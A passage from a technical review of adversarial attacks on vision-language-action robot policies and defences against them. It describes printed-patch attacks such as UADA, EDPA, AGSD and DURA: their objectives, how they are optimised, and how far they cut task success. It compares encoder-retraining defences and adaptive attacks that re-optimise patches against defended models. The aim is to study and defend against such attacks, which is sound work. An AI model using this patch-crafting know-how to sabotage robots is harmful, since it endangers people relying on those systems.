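The benefit of altering the critic's images is less certain than the collapse. The large image-processing part of each policy was frozen, so the critic could affect the actor only through its estimates. Grooten and Vanschoren argue that a critic produces more reliable estimates if it scores clean and altered images similarly. That could explain better learning in general, but it is less clear why an actor that never saw an altered image became so much better with noisy ones. They also trained each configuration only once. On noisy images and changed camera positions, π0.5 without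 augmentation was ahead for much of the training, by as much as 12 points after 200 rounds, and fell behind only in the last quarter. A second run might therefore give a noticeably different gain, whereas the collapse appeared in all four runs that altered the actor's images.

### Disturbing the demonstration

A laboratory without a good simulator can put recoveries into its demonstrations. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, had one person steer the robot while a second person interfered. The second person moved or turned a piece of fruit when the gripper came within 15 cm of it, and sometimes changed the instruction after the robot had grasped the fruit. The first person had to adapt, so each recording contained corrections, and often a failed grasp followed by another attempt.

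They fine-tuned one copy of π0 on 80 such demonstrations and another on 120 ordinary ones, which had about the same number of frames in total. The task was to put fruit on a plate, with ten real-world trials for each part of the task. When a person moved the fruit or the plate during the test, the policy trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded in an average of 88% of trials, and the other policy never succeeded. A policy trained on about a fifth of the disturbed data averaged 65% success over a mix of still and changing scenes, compared with 24% for the policy trained on all the ordinary data.

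Part of this difference comes from where the fruit was placed. The ordinary demonstrations had it near the centre of the table at one height, while the disturbed ones covered the whole table and several heights. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations also scored zero when the fruit lay still in an unfamiliar place, so it had probably never learned to reach there. A fairer comparison would use ordinary demonstrations with the fruit in varied positions. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much the interference itself contributed.

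Recording and labelling took about 70 minutes for the ordinary data and 73 for the disturbed data. Including the second person's time, the disturbed data took just over two hours of work, which is still modest. The method also avoids a problem with altering recorded actions, because a person shows the right response after the disturbance. However, it has no inner maximisation, because the second person makes the task harder for the human operator rather than looking for the policy's weaknesses.

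### Searching for scenes that defeat the policy

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) comes closer to using an adversary in closed loop. Its method, Q-DEG, runs a VLA policy in many simulated scenes and searches for varied ones in which the policy fails but the task is still possible. It then fine-tunes the policy on examples of the task done successfully in such scenes. Across three VLA policies, this improved success on difficult versions of LIBERO's Spatial tasks by up to 43.78%. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, and by less than it did after fine-tuning on randomly generated scenes. In trials with a real arm, the fine-tuned policy was better at moving towards a bowl in a new place instead of returning to a memorised position.

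Q-DEG evaluates a scene over complete attempts, so it accounts for compounding errors, which a search on single frames cannot do. But it sets up the scene before the robot starts, while Pinto and colleagues' opponent responds to every movement. Published work that trains a full VLA policy against a learned opponent that responds during the task is hard to find.

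## Printed patches and the visual encoder: the EDPA defence

A printed patch is a simpler attack than one that learns to respond to the robot's movements, because its pattern is fixed before the task begins. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) used a single patch to reduce OpenVLA's success in simulation to zero. Xu and colleagues later proposed a defence that retrains only the visual encoder, so that it produces nearly the same vectors for an image with or without a patch. The retraining needs no loss on the robot's actions. The defence restores much of the lost success on short tasks but little on long ones, and some other patches still overcome it almost completely.

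### What a patch may change

Xu and colleagues argue that few attackers can add faint noise to every pixel, because that requires editing the robot's camera images directly. An attacker who uses a printed patch only needs access to the room.

Let $v$ be the camera image, $\delta$ the patch, and $p$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The policy receives

$$v\oplus\delta = (1-p)\odot v + p\odot\delta$$

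where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $y$ as the correct action, the min-max problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{v,y,p}\left[L(\theta,\, v\oplus\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Each value in $\delta$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 255. The maximum is now taken outside the average, because one printed pattern must work in every frame and often across many tasks and positions. On average, such a pattern can do no more harm than a separate pattern for each frame would. The attacker can no longer tailor the change to each image but is free to make large changes.

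Xu and colleagues used a patch of 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. Faint noise within the usual limit can change all 150,528 colour values by 8 levels each, a total of about 1.2 million levels. The patch covers 7,500 values, and changing them by 128 levels on average would total 960,000. The totals are similar, but training only against faint noise never changes any value by more than 8 levels.

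A limit on a patch's area is less definite than a limit on brightness changes. A printed square takes up about four times as many pixels when the camera is half as far away, and both groups found that larger patches cause more failures. A patch can also hide the object the robot needs, leaving the image without the information for choosing the right movement. Wang, Han and colleagues placed their patches where they covered neither objects nor the robot.

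### Patches that target the action

An ordinary attack on a classifier lowers the probability of the correct class, but with OpenVLA this may only shift the output to a neighbouring bin. Wang, Han and colleagues therefore designed attacks that account for the distance between movements.

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) calculates the average of the bin values, weighted by the model's probabilities, and pushes it towards the end of the range farthest from the correct value. Suppose the correct shift is 0.30 in a range from −1 to 1. If the model gives 0.30 a probability of 80% and −0.50 a probability of 20%, the average is 0.14, and the search changes the patch to bring that average closer to −1. The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) targets the three numbers that set the hand's movement through space, to turn that movement away from its correct direction. A third attack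 steers the policy towards an action the attacker chooses, such as staying still.

The group made patches on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long suite and tested them on all four suites, with 500 attempts in each. On average, the policies succeeded in 76.5% of attempts without a patch and 71.7% with a patch of random noise. Success fell to 10.3% with UPA, less than 1% with the ordinary classifier attack, and zero with UADA. UADA's advantage over the classifier attack was larger when the group made the patches on the general OpenVLA model with real-world recordings, then used them against the LIBERO versions. Success was then 43.6% on the Object suite and 20.0% on Goal with the classifier attack, but still zero on both with UADA.

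On a real UR10e arm, a UADA patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) found a larger effect with a UPA patch on a WidowX arm, where OpenVLA's successes fell from 19 out of 20 to 5. In one trial in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a Franka arm stopped when a patch entered the camera's view, resumed when the patch left, and stopped again when it returned.

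Wang, Han and colleagues also tried four existing defences, and their patches got past most of them.

### A patch that targets the encoder

UADA needs gradients from the whole policy and depends on how OpenVLA's tokens represent movement. Xu and colleagues' Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) needs access only to the parts that encode the image and the instruction, so it also works on policies with continuous actions.

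The EDPA search has two aims, neither of which involves the robot's actions. It makes the vector for each region of the image differ as much as possible from its vector without the patch, and it changes how similar the image vectors are to the vectors for the instruction's words. The two aims have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. (The paper prints their formulas under each other's headings.)

EDPA reduced OpenVLA's task success rate to zero in all four LIBERO suites. A patch made with images from the Spatial suite alone had the same effect on the other three. When the attacker had only the general OpenVLA model, not the versions fine-tuned for LIBERO, the average task success rate under the patch was about 25%. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) develops this approach further with a single patch that transfers between different VLA models.

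Two other policies resisted EDPA better. With a patch in each camera view, OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA that adds a wrist camera, succeeded in 35% of attempts on average, and π0 in 54%. Many of the patches resemble parts of a robot arm, and Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA's encoder may have become too sensitive to that shape because an arm appears in almost every picture it learned from. They suggest that π0 may be less sensitive because it saw wrist-camera images from the start of its robot training.

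### Retraining the encoder

The defence keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and trains a second copy, $E$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\alpha\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2\right]$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first term keeps the vectors for clean images where they were. The second pulls the vectors for patched images towards the original vectors for the same images without the patch. Training repeats these steps 50,000 times:

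1. Take 16 camera images with their instructions from the robot recordings.
2. Change the patch by one small step, of 2 brightness levels per value, in the direction that increases the EDPA objective.
3. Put the patch into the images and update the encoder to lower the loss above.
4. After every 1,000 repetitions, replace the patch with random noise and start its search again.

At 2 levels per step, a pixel value needs about 128 steps to cross the full brightness range, so 1,000 steps are more than enough for a strong pattern to form. The encoder learns from the intermediate patches as well as the finished ones, and the resets prevent it from adapting to a single pattern.

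If the second term reached zero for every possible patch, the rest of the policy would receive the same input with or without a patch and produce the same movement. The trainer can therefore leave the language model and the action head out of the search. This saves most of the computation, because most of OpenVLA's parameters are in its language model. The trainer also doesn't have to decide which of several good movements is correct, because the aim is only for the policy to do what it would have done without the patch.

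This is adversarial training because it contains an inner search, but the search approximates the worst case less closely than the one for image classifiers. Training updates the patch by one step per batch, and the step is chosen to increase the EDPA objective instead of the loss that the encoder minimises. EDPA compares only the directions of the vectors, while the defence loss also depends on their lengths. The search therefore does not favour patches that raise the defence loss by making the vectors much longer without changing their directions.

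### Results on OpenVLA

Xu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA, the weakest of their three policies, with 500 attempts per suite and three repetitions. Each cell below gives the success rate before and after the defence.

| Suite | No patch | Random patch | EDPA | UADA | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% → 82.1% | 65.2% → 80.6% | 0% → 60.6% | 1.1% → 34.6% | 0.9% → 53.4% |
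| Object | 88.0% → 82.7% | 60.8% → 84.0% | 0% → 41.4% | 7.5% → 41.2% | 7.9% → 56.1% |
| Goal | 73.1% → 77.2% | 62.1% → 77.0% | 0% → 26.1% | 1.4% → 8.4% | 1.1% → 31.7% |
| Long | 51.9% → 51.0% | 25.1% → 49.8% | 0% → 8.8% | 0.4% → 2.6% | 0.4% → 13.3% |

The defence removed nearly all the harm from random patches. Against EDPA, it raised average success from zero to 34%. Average success was 39% against UPA patches, which were not used in training, so some of the protection carries over to other patterns. An attacker who re-optimises the patch against the defended policy does more damage than these figures show.

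Xu and colleagues report that the defence lowers clean success by 1.6 points on average. Clean success fell by 3.8 points on Spatial and 5.3 on Object, and it rose by 4.1 on Goal. The rise may only reflect a low baseline in their tests, since Wang, Han and colleagues measured 79.2% for the undefended policy on Goal. With Wang, Han and colleagues' figures as the baseline, the average drop would be about three points, which is still small compared with the success the defence adds under attack.

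Under EDPA, the defended policy kept about 74% of its clean success on the Spatial suite but only 17% on Long. Compounding errors explain part of this difference. If a Spatial attempt takes 220 steps and the patch is equally likely to ruin the attempt at every step, the policy would keep about 49% of its clean success on a 520-step Long attempt. The measured 17% is much lower, so something else must also make Long tasks harder to protect, perhaps their mix of different objects, layouts and goals.

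*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for the same defence. With it, OpenVLA reached 60.4% under EDPA on Goal and 27.6% on Long, two to three times the figures Xu and colleagues reported. Details such as the position of the patch may explain the difference, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

The defence also worked on the stronger policies. With patches in both camera views, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 22.2% to 96.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 85.2% on Long. It raised π0's from 49.6% to 89.4% on Goal and from 32.8% to 72.6% on Long, though π0's success without a patch fell by about two points. On a real PiPER arm with a printed EDPA patch, π0 succeeded in 20.3% of attempts without the defence and 48.5% with it, compared with 68.0% when there was no patch. Each condition had 100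 trials for each of four tasks, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gain of this size.

### Reusing the defence on another task

The defence loss has no term for the task or the action, so the retrained encoder might protect a policy on tasks outside its training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this by subtracting the original encoder's parameters from the retrained ones and adding the difference to a policy for another suite. The difference learned on Spatial raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under EDPA to 87.2% on Goal and 68.6% on Long, with no training against patches on either suite.

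Averaging the differences learned on Spatial and Object gave worse results, 76.6% on Goal and 62.0% on Long. The two differences are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, so their average is only 74% as long as they are. Rescaling the average to the original length raised success to 95.4% on Goal and 79.4% on Long. Summing the two differences overshot the original length, which lowered success under attack to about the level of the plain average or below and also reduced clean success.

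### What feature matching leaves out

The defence treats every error in the encoder's vectors as equally important, but some errors change the robot's movement much more than others. For a small error $\Delta f$ in the vectors, the change in the action is approximately $\Delta a = J\,\Delta f$, where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly the action depends on each number the encoder produces. Then

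$$\lVert\Delta a\rVert^2 \approx \Delta f^{\top} J^{\top}J\,\Delta f, \qquad\text{while the defence lowers}\qquad \lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 = \Delta f^{\top}\Delta f$$

Suppose the action changes by 10 for each unit of change in a number that describes the gripper's position, and by 0.1 for each unit of change in a number that describes the tablecloth. An error of 0.1 in the gripper number changes the action by 1 and adds 0.01 to the loss. An error of 1 in the tablecloth number changes the action by 0.1 and adds 1 to the loss. Training would mostly reduce the tablecloth error, even though the gripper error changes the action ten times as much. Weighting the errors by their effect on the action requires $J$, and computing $J$ requires gradients through the rest of the policy, which the defence was meant to avoid.

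The results of Xu and colleagues fit this account. EDPA patches maximise errors in the vectors, while UADA patches maximise errors in the action. EDPA was slightly stronger against the undefended policy, but UADA was stronger against the defended one, which averaged 22% success under UADA and 34% under EDPA. The defence was trained only on EDPA patches, though, so unfamiliarity with UADA patches may explain part of the gap.

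Errors about the robot's own position seem to be among the most harmful. Wang, Xu and Li found that a UADA patch mainly changes the vectors near the patch and makes them resemble those of a robot arm. They then added an unoptimised picture of a second arm to the scene. OpenVLA's success rate fell to 1–7%, depending on the suite, and π0's fell to 25–61%.

They also optimised UADA patches while changing the vectors for the real arm as little as possible. As they enforced this condition more strictly, the attack weakened until it was about as harmful as random noise. Any strict condition weakens an attack, so the experiment would be more informative with a comparison in which the background vectors had to stay the same instead.

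The clearest evidence comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*. A VLA policy's action tokens give more attention, or weight, to some regions of the image than to others. The group designed a patch called AGSD that draws this attention to itself. With the patch present, OpenVLA with the EDPA defence succeeded in only 0.2% to 9.8% of attempts, depending on the suite.

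Their own defence, SARF, also retrains only the encoder, but its loss includes the attention of the action tokens, which has to match that of the original policy on a clean image. Further terms keep the vectors close to the originals and preserve the relations between image regions that matter for the instruction. Under AGSD, SARF reached an average success rate of 71%, even with a patch re-optimised against it, and its clean success was almost unchanged. On the Spatial suite, the contribution of each term was as follows:

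| Loss used to retrain the encoder | No patch | AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Without the attention term | 85.8% | 12.5% |
| Without the term for region relations | 86.0% | 64.2% |
| Without the feature-matching term | 68.4% | 62.8% |

Feature matching preserved ordinary performance, while the attention term provided most of the protection against this patch. The attention term adds back some of the computation of a full search, because it requires running the policy's attention layers as well as the encoder. It also has to be adapted for policies like π0, which turn images into actions differently.

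The same group designed the attack and SARF, the winning defence, so the simulated comparison may favour SARF. The EDPA defence helped more on a real PiPER arm than in simulation. Under a printed AGSD patch, average success over three tasks rose from 23.0% to 40.7% with the EDPA defence and to 65.0% with SARF.

### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Feature matching was already used for models that answer questions about pictures. Many of these models use CLIP's visual encoder. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors that are similar when the image fits the text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "A photo of a horse".

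TeCoA, a method from 2023, trains CLIP's encoder against faint noise with a cross-entropy loss on ImageNet's classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified two drawbacks of this loss. It only protects the comparison with ImageNet's class names, so other concepts may become distorted. It also ignores the length of the image vector, because it uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same loss, but a language model would receive numbers twice as large from the second.

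Their alternative, FARE, searches for the faint noise that moves the vector furthest from its original position and trains the encoder to undo the shift:

$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert E(z)-E_0(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

This is nearly the second term of the EDPA defence. FARE needs no separate term for clean images because its perturbation budget includes the unchanged image. A patch always covers part of the image, so Xu and colleagues had to add a clean term. FARE's search is also stricter, running ten PGD steps per image to maximise the same loss that the encoder is trained to minimise. Training FARE took only about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

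Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small shift in the image vector changes its cosine similarity to any text only slightly. If the original vector has length 10 and moves by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1. A robot policy has no comparable guarantee, because it computes its action from the vectors with a whole language model rather than a single cosine.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods in CARE. CARE trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, adds a term that keeps their outputs on clean images similar, and uses a running average of their parameters as the final model. The table shows the scores when each encoder replaces the original in LLaVA, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. Each score is an average over two captioning and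 two question-answering tests, calculated from the results of both papers. The averages mix two scales, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Budget of 2 levels | Budget of 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| CARE | 64.6 | 38.6 | 27.4 |

FARE did better than TeCoA in all three columns. The order was reversed on ImageNet, where TeCoA's loss directly measures the classification errors being tested. At a budget of 4 levels, TeCoA classified 44.3% of attacked images correctly, FARE 33.3% and CARE 47.1%. On 13 other image collections, TeCoA and FARE were about equal, at 31.9% and 32.4%, and CARE reached 34.5%. A loss tied to the final answer therefore gave TeCoA an 11-point lead over FARE on the task it was made for, but no advantage when the encoder was used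 for other tasks. Training a robot's encoder on an action loss might similarly protect it better on the training tasks and less well on new ones.

No one seems to have published a test of a TeCoA, FARE or CARE encoder in a VLA policy. OpenVLA's language model was trained on vectors from SigLIP and DINOv2, so a robust version of CLIP would not fit without further training. Schlarmann and colleagues expect their method to work on any model with a layer of vectors that links images to another kind of data, and one could apply it to SigLIP and DINOv2 directly. But the resulting encoders would be protected against faint noise, and a patch changes pixels far more than such noise does.

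## When the attacker adapts to the defence

A defended policy can look safer than it is if testers attack it with a patch that they made for the original model. Retraining moves the encoder's weak points, so the old pattern may now do little harm while a different one does a great deal. Let $S(\theta,\delta)$ be the success rate of a policy with parameters $\theta$ under a patch $\delta$. If $\theta'$ stands for the defended parameters and $\delta_0$ for the patch made for the original policy, then

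$$\min_{\delta}\, S(\theta',\delta)\;\le\; S(\theta',\delta_0)$$

A test with a fixed patch measures how well the defended policy withstands that one patch. An adaptive attack optimises a new patch against the defended policy, which brings the result closer to the worst case. Fixed patches can therefore overstate the protection, and a fixed-patch result doesn't show by how much.

Researchers learned this from a series of broken classifier defences. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) cites two well-known warnings. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences seemed strong only because they made the gradient useless to the attacker. For example, rounding every pixel to a few brightness levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. If the attacker computes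 the gradient as if the rounding were absent, the attack works again. Adversarial training, as done by Mądry and colleagues, has lasted better. They attacked the trained network itself from the start, and the later AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by only about two points.

### Adding a defence to another policy

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive patches on policies with the EDPA defence, which retrains the visual encoder to produce nearly the same vectors with and without a patch. Some policies had trained with the defence on their own suite, while others had only received parameter changes learned on other suites. Adding these changes only makes sense if each parameter plays the same role in both encoders, so the encoders need the same architecture and starting point. The group never moved changes between OpenVLA and π0.

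The group's method for rescaling the average of two changes is called SN-TRV. Suppose an encoder had two parameters, and the defence changed them by (6, 0) on one task and by (0, 8) on the other. The average is (3, 4), which has length 5, although the original changes have lengths 6 and 8. SN-TRV keeps the direction of the average $\bar\Delta$ and gives it the mean length $r$ of the two changes, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$:

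$$\Delta = \frac{r}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}\,\bar\Delta, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\Delta_1\rVert+\lVert\Delta_2\rVert\right)$$

In the example, $r$ is 7, so SN-TRV multiplies the average by 1.4 and gets (4.2, 5.6). For OpenVLA-OFT's encoders, with the Spatial and Object suites as sources, the factor was 1.35.

The evidence that a longer change protects better comes from testing several factors, not from the shrinkage, which only reflects geometry. Under fixed patches in both camera views, success on Goal was 91.8% with a factor of 1.25, 95.4% with 1.35 and 93.6% with 1.41. The exact value makes little difference within this range. The formula is useful in practice because it finds a suitable factor without any attack data from the new task.

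The content of the combined change matters as well as its length. The group also built a version that kept only the half of the encoder's parameter groups in which the two changes agreed best, and scaled it to the same total length. It reached 89.4% on Goal, six points less than SN-TRV, so the parts on which the two defences disagree seem to be useful too. The experiments combine only two changes, and averaging changes from many source tasks could weaken these parts. If ten changes had equal lengths and were all at right angles to each other, the rescaled average would contain only 32% of each, compared with 71% for two.

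### Patches made for the defended policy

For the adaptive test, the group reran the EDPA patch search on each defended OpenVLA-OFT policy, again for 50,000 steps. They made one patch for the main camera and one for the wrist camera, then applied both at once. Each success rate below comes from 500 attempts.

| Encoder of OpenVLA-OFT | Goal, fixed | Goal, adaptive | Long, fixed | Long, adaptive |
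|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| EDPA defence trained on the target suite | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Change from Spatial alone | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average of two changes | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| SN-TRV | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

When the attacker adapted to the defence trained on the target suite, the policy's success rate fell by 10.8 percentage points on Goal and 41.4 on Long. The failure rate nearly quadrupled in both suites, from 3.8% to 14.6% on Goal and from 14.8% to 56.2% on Long. The drop was larger on Long because the defended policy already failed more often there. The defence still kept part of the gain in success rate it had achieved against fixed patches, 85% on Goal and 45% on Long.

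SN-TRV did about as well as training on the target suite. Its lead on Long and its deficit on Goal are small enough to be due to chance. It also stayed nearly 20 points ahead of the plain average, so the benefit of the longer change did not come only from testing with outdated patches.

The adaptive figures are still not a worst case, because the group optimised the two patches separately. On Long, the original policy succeeded in 68.4% of attempts when only the main camera had a patch and 48.2% when only the wrist camera had one. If the patches' effects were independent, about 35% of attempts would succeed with both, but only 10% did. The policy can apparently use one view to make up for damage to the other, and a joint search could look for pairs of patches that prevent this.

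### An attack on attention

An attacker can also change what the patch is meant to disrupt. The re-optimised patches above were still optimised to distort the encoder's vectors, as in EDPA, and the defence trains against that distortion. AGSD, the same team's patch from August 2026, instead draws the action tokens' attention to itself.

For each action token, a VLA policy gives every region of the image a score. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights always add up to 100%. Suppose the gripper and the bowl each score 2, and the table and the patch each score 0. The weights are then 44%, 44%, 6% and 6%. If the patch's score rises to 5, its weight rises to 90%, and the weights of the gripper and the bowl fall to 4.5% each. The policy then receives little information about either, even if the encoder still represents both correctly.

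Two further terms in AGSD's objective distort the image vectors and weaken their match with the instruction. The search also rotates, resizes and moves the patch at random so that the printed patch works from different positions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AGSD patches reduced the average success rate of the undefended OpenVLA-OFT to about 2% and of π0 to 37%, compared with 35% and 54% for EDPA patches.

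The main loss term in SARF, the team's defence, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights on the patched image and the original policy's weights on the clean image. It is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. In the example, the divergence between the weights before and after the attack is 0.42. Training lowers this divergence by changing the encoder until the action tokens again attend mainly to the gripper and the bowl.

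The November experiments compare both defences, and their transferred versions, on OpenVLA:

| Defence | Goal, no patch | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EDPA defence | 77.2% | 60.4% | 2.8% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| EDPA defence, transferred by SN-TRV | 74.4% | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| SARF | 79.0% | 74.6% | 73.0% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
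| SARF, transferred by SN-TRV | 76.2% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

The transferred changes protected against the same attacks as the training they came from. Those from SARF protected against both EDPA and AGSD, while those from the EDPA defence protected only against EDPA. A laboratory that reuses the EDPA defence would therefore remain vulnerable to AGSD.

It is less clear how hard the SARF policy's own test was. The August paper says the AGSD patches in this test were re-optimised against SARF. The November paper reports almost the same results, with 43.2% on Long in both papers and 73.0% on Goal compared with 73.5% in August. However, it says that patches are made for the original policy unless it calls them adaptive. If the August description is right, re-optimisation achieved very little against SARF.

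That would be impressive, but the same result could occur because the search failed to find a working attack. One way to check is to enlarge the patch until any working attack must succeed. Yin and Zhang varied the patch size only for the undefended OpenVLA, which failed in 70–80% of attempts when the patch covered 2% of the view and in all of them at 5%. The adaptive search also kept AGSD's own objective. Nobody seems to have re-optimised UADA, which targets the robot's movement, against SARF. Such an attack could leave the attention weights nearly normal while changing the information the policy extracts from the regions it attends to.

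*VLAGuard* presents close variants of the same attack and defence. Its defence, APFT, adds a term to SARF's loss that makes attention move from frame to frame as it would without a patch, because attention tends to stay on a patch once captured. With patches re-optimised against the defended encoder, OpenVLA succeeded in 74.1% of attempts on average, compared with 76.7% without a patch. Leaving out the new term lowered the success rate to 71.4%, so most of the protection comes from matching attention within each frame.

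### Two scores for the same defence

Patch position may not be the only reason the EDPA defence scored 60.4% on Goal in the November paper but 26.1% in the original tests by Xu and colleagues. Both groups trained the encoder for 50,000 steps, so the amount of training doesn't explain the gap.

In the August paper, Zhang and colleagues still gave 26.1%, and their average scores for the EDPA defence match those of Xu and colleagues to the first decimal in every condition that both papers cover. Separate simulation runs would normally differ by a point or so, which suggests that Zhang's team copied these scores. In November, only the scores under EDPA had risen. The defended policy's success without a patch was still 77.2% on Goal and 51.0% on Long, and its success under AGSD was also unchanged. By then the team had probably run the EDPA test itself, using patches made for the original policy.

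Xu and colleagues do not state which policy they made their test patches for. If they re-optimised the patches against the defended encoder, 26.1% is an adaptive result and 60.4% a fixed one. That large a difference is plausible, because adaptive patches cut the same defence's success by about half on OpenVLA-OFT's Long suite. But neither group confirms this explanation, and differences in patch placement could also account for the gap. The lower figure is the safer one to plan with for anyone relying on the defence.

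*VLAGuard* does not settle the question, because its scores for the EDPA defence contain what looks like a copying error. In the August paper, the success rates on the Object suite are 41.2% under UADA, 56.1% under UPA, 41.4% under EDPA and 0.2% under AGSD. *VLAGuard* lists 56.1%, 41.4% and 0.2% for the first three attacks, which in each case is the August paper's figure for the next attack in the list. The SARF team lists adaptive attacks by outside groups as future work.

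### Trials on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues also tested transferred defences for π0 in the PiPER arm trials with a printed EDPA patch. The tasks were to pick up and place an object, open a drawer, stack a cube, and complete a longer sequence. The defence for each task was transferred from two of the other tasks.

| Condition | Average success | Longer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no patch | 68.0% | 56.0% |
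| Original policy, printed patch | 20.3% | 12.0% |
| EDPA defence trained on the target task | 48.5% | 42.0% |
| SN-TRV from two other tasks | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| Change from one other task | 27.5% | 22.0% |

SN-TRV again came close to training on the target task, and the 2.7-point difference could be due to chance. The change from a single source helped much less than in simulation, where the change from Spatial alone gave π0 80–90% of SN-TRV's gain. On the real arm, a single source gave only 28% of it, probably because each real source was one task, whereas each simulated source was a suite of ten. The group did not test the plain average on the arm, so the benefit of the second task cannot be separated from that of the rescaling.

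*VLAGuard* used the same type of arm with a patch that attacks attention, in 2,000 trials over five tasks. The patch reduced average success from 71.6% to 23.0%. Success under attack was 40.6% with the EDPA defence and 67.4% with APFT.

In these trials, the defended policies appear to have faced the same printed patch as the original policy, so no one has shown whether an adaptive patch works against these defences on a real robot. Both groups of trials measured success without a patch only for the original policy, so it is unknown how much the defences lower success on the arm in normal operation. In simulation without a patch, SN-TRV lowered π0's success on Long from 81.0% to 75.8%.

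### Newer patches

Several patch attacks from late 2025 and 2026 differ considerably from those used to train the defences. None of the four below appears to have been tested against an adversarially trained policy yet.

*DURA*, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, makes patches that look like ordinary pictures. It adds noise to a harmless image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, adjusting the picture at each step so that it pushes the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. If the attacker can't compute gradients, DURA tries many slightly different pictures and observes how the policy moves the robot. In simulation, the harmless picture alone lowered OpenVLA's average success from 76.5% to 60.5%, and the gradient-free attack lowered it to 14%. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the patches still work after common transformations of the camera image,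 but that is a much weaker test than using them against a retrained encoder. EDPA's training patches start from random noise and often end up resembling robot arms, so a defended encoder may never have been trained on anything like DURA's pictures.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind UADA) describes another attack, which optimises a patch on only the first 10 to 40 frames of a task and leaves it in place for the rest. When the patch was optimised on 30 frames, OpenVLA's average success rate was 19%. Compressing the images as JPEG files raised this only to about 21%, and blurring them to about 20%. The attack places the patch where the policy's attention is strongest, so in some scenes it may simply hide something the robot needs to see.

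Making such a patch took less than a minute on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 6 to 13 minutes for a search over whole attempts. An attacker with access to the model could therefore adapt to a particular scene almost immediately. On a real robot arm, a printed patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a 25 cm square patch that lies beneath an object. Moving the same patch under another object changes which part of the task it disrupts. The simulation draws the patch in the correct perspective in both camera views and hides the parts that objects cover, which is more realistic than pasting a separate patch into each view, as the adaptive EDPA test did. The attack maximises the change in the last internal vectors before the policy outputs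 a movement, so it can exploit weaknesses that defending the encoder does not remove. Liu and colleagues optimised the patch on one policy, FastWAM, and tested it on another, LaWAM. LaWAM's average success fell from 99% to about 37%, while a random patch left it at 92%.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* comes closest to testing a defended model. Its attack, UPA-RFAS, is meant to transfer to policies the attacker can't access, and earlier work on classifiers found that attacks made on robust models transfer better. The paper calls adversarial training of large VLA policies "practically prohibitive" and imitates it instead. Before each patch update, the search adds faint noise to the image to weaken the patch's effect, then updates the patch to overcome it. The full attack cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites from 98.25% to 5.75%. Imitating a defended model contributed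 little, however. In a harder transfer test, the policy succeeded in 61.5% of attempts when the attack included the noise step and 62.25% when it didn't.

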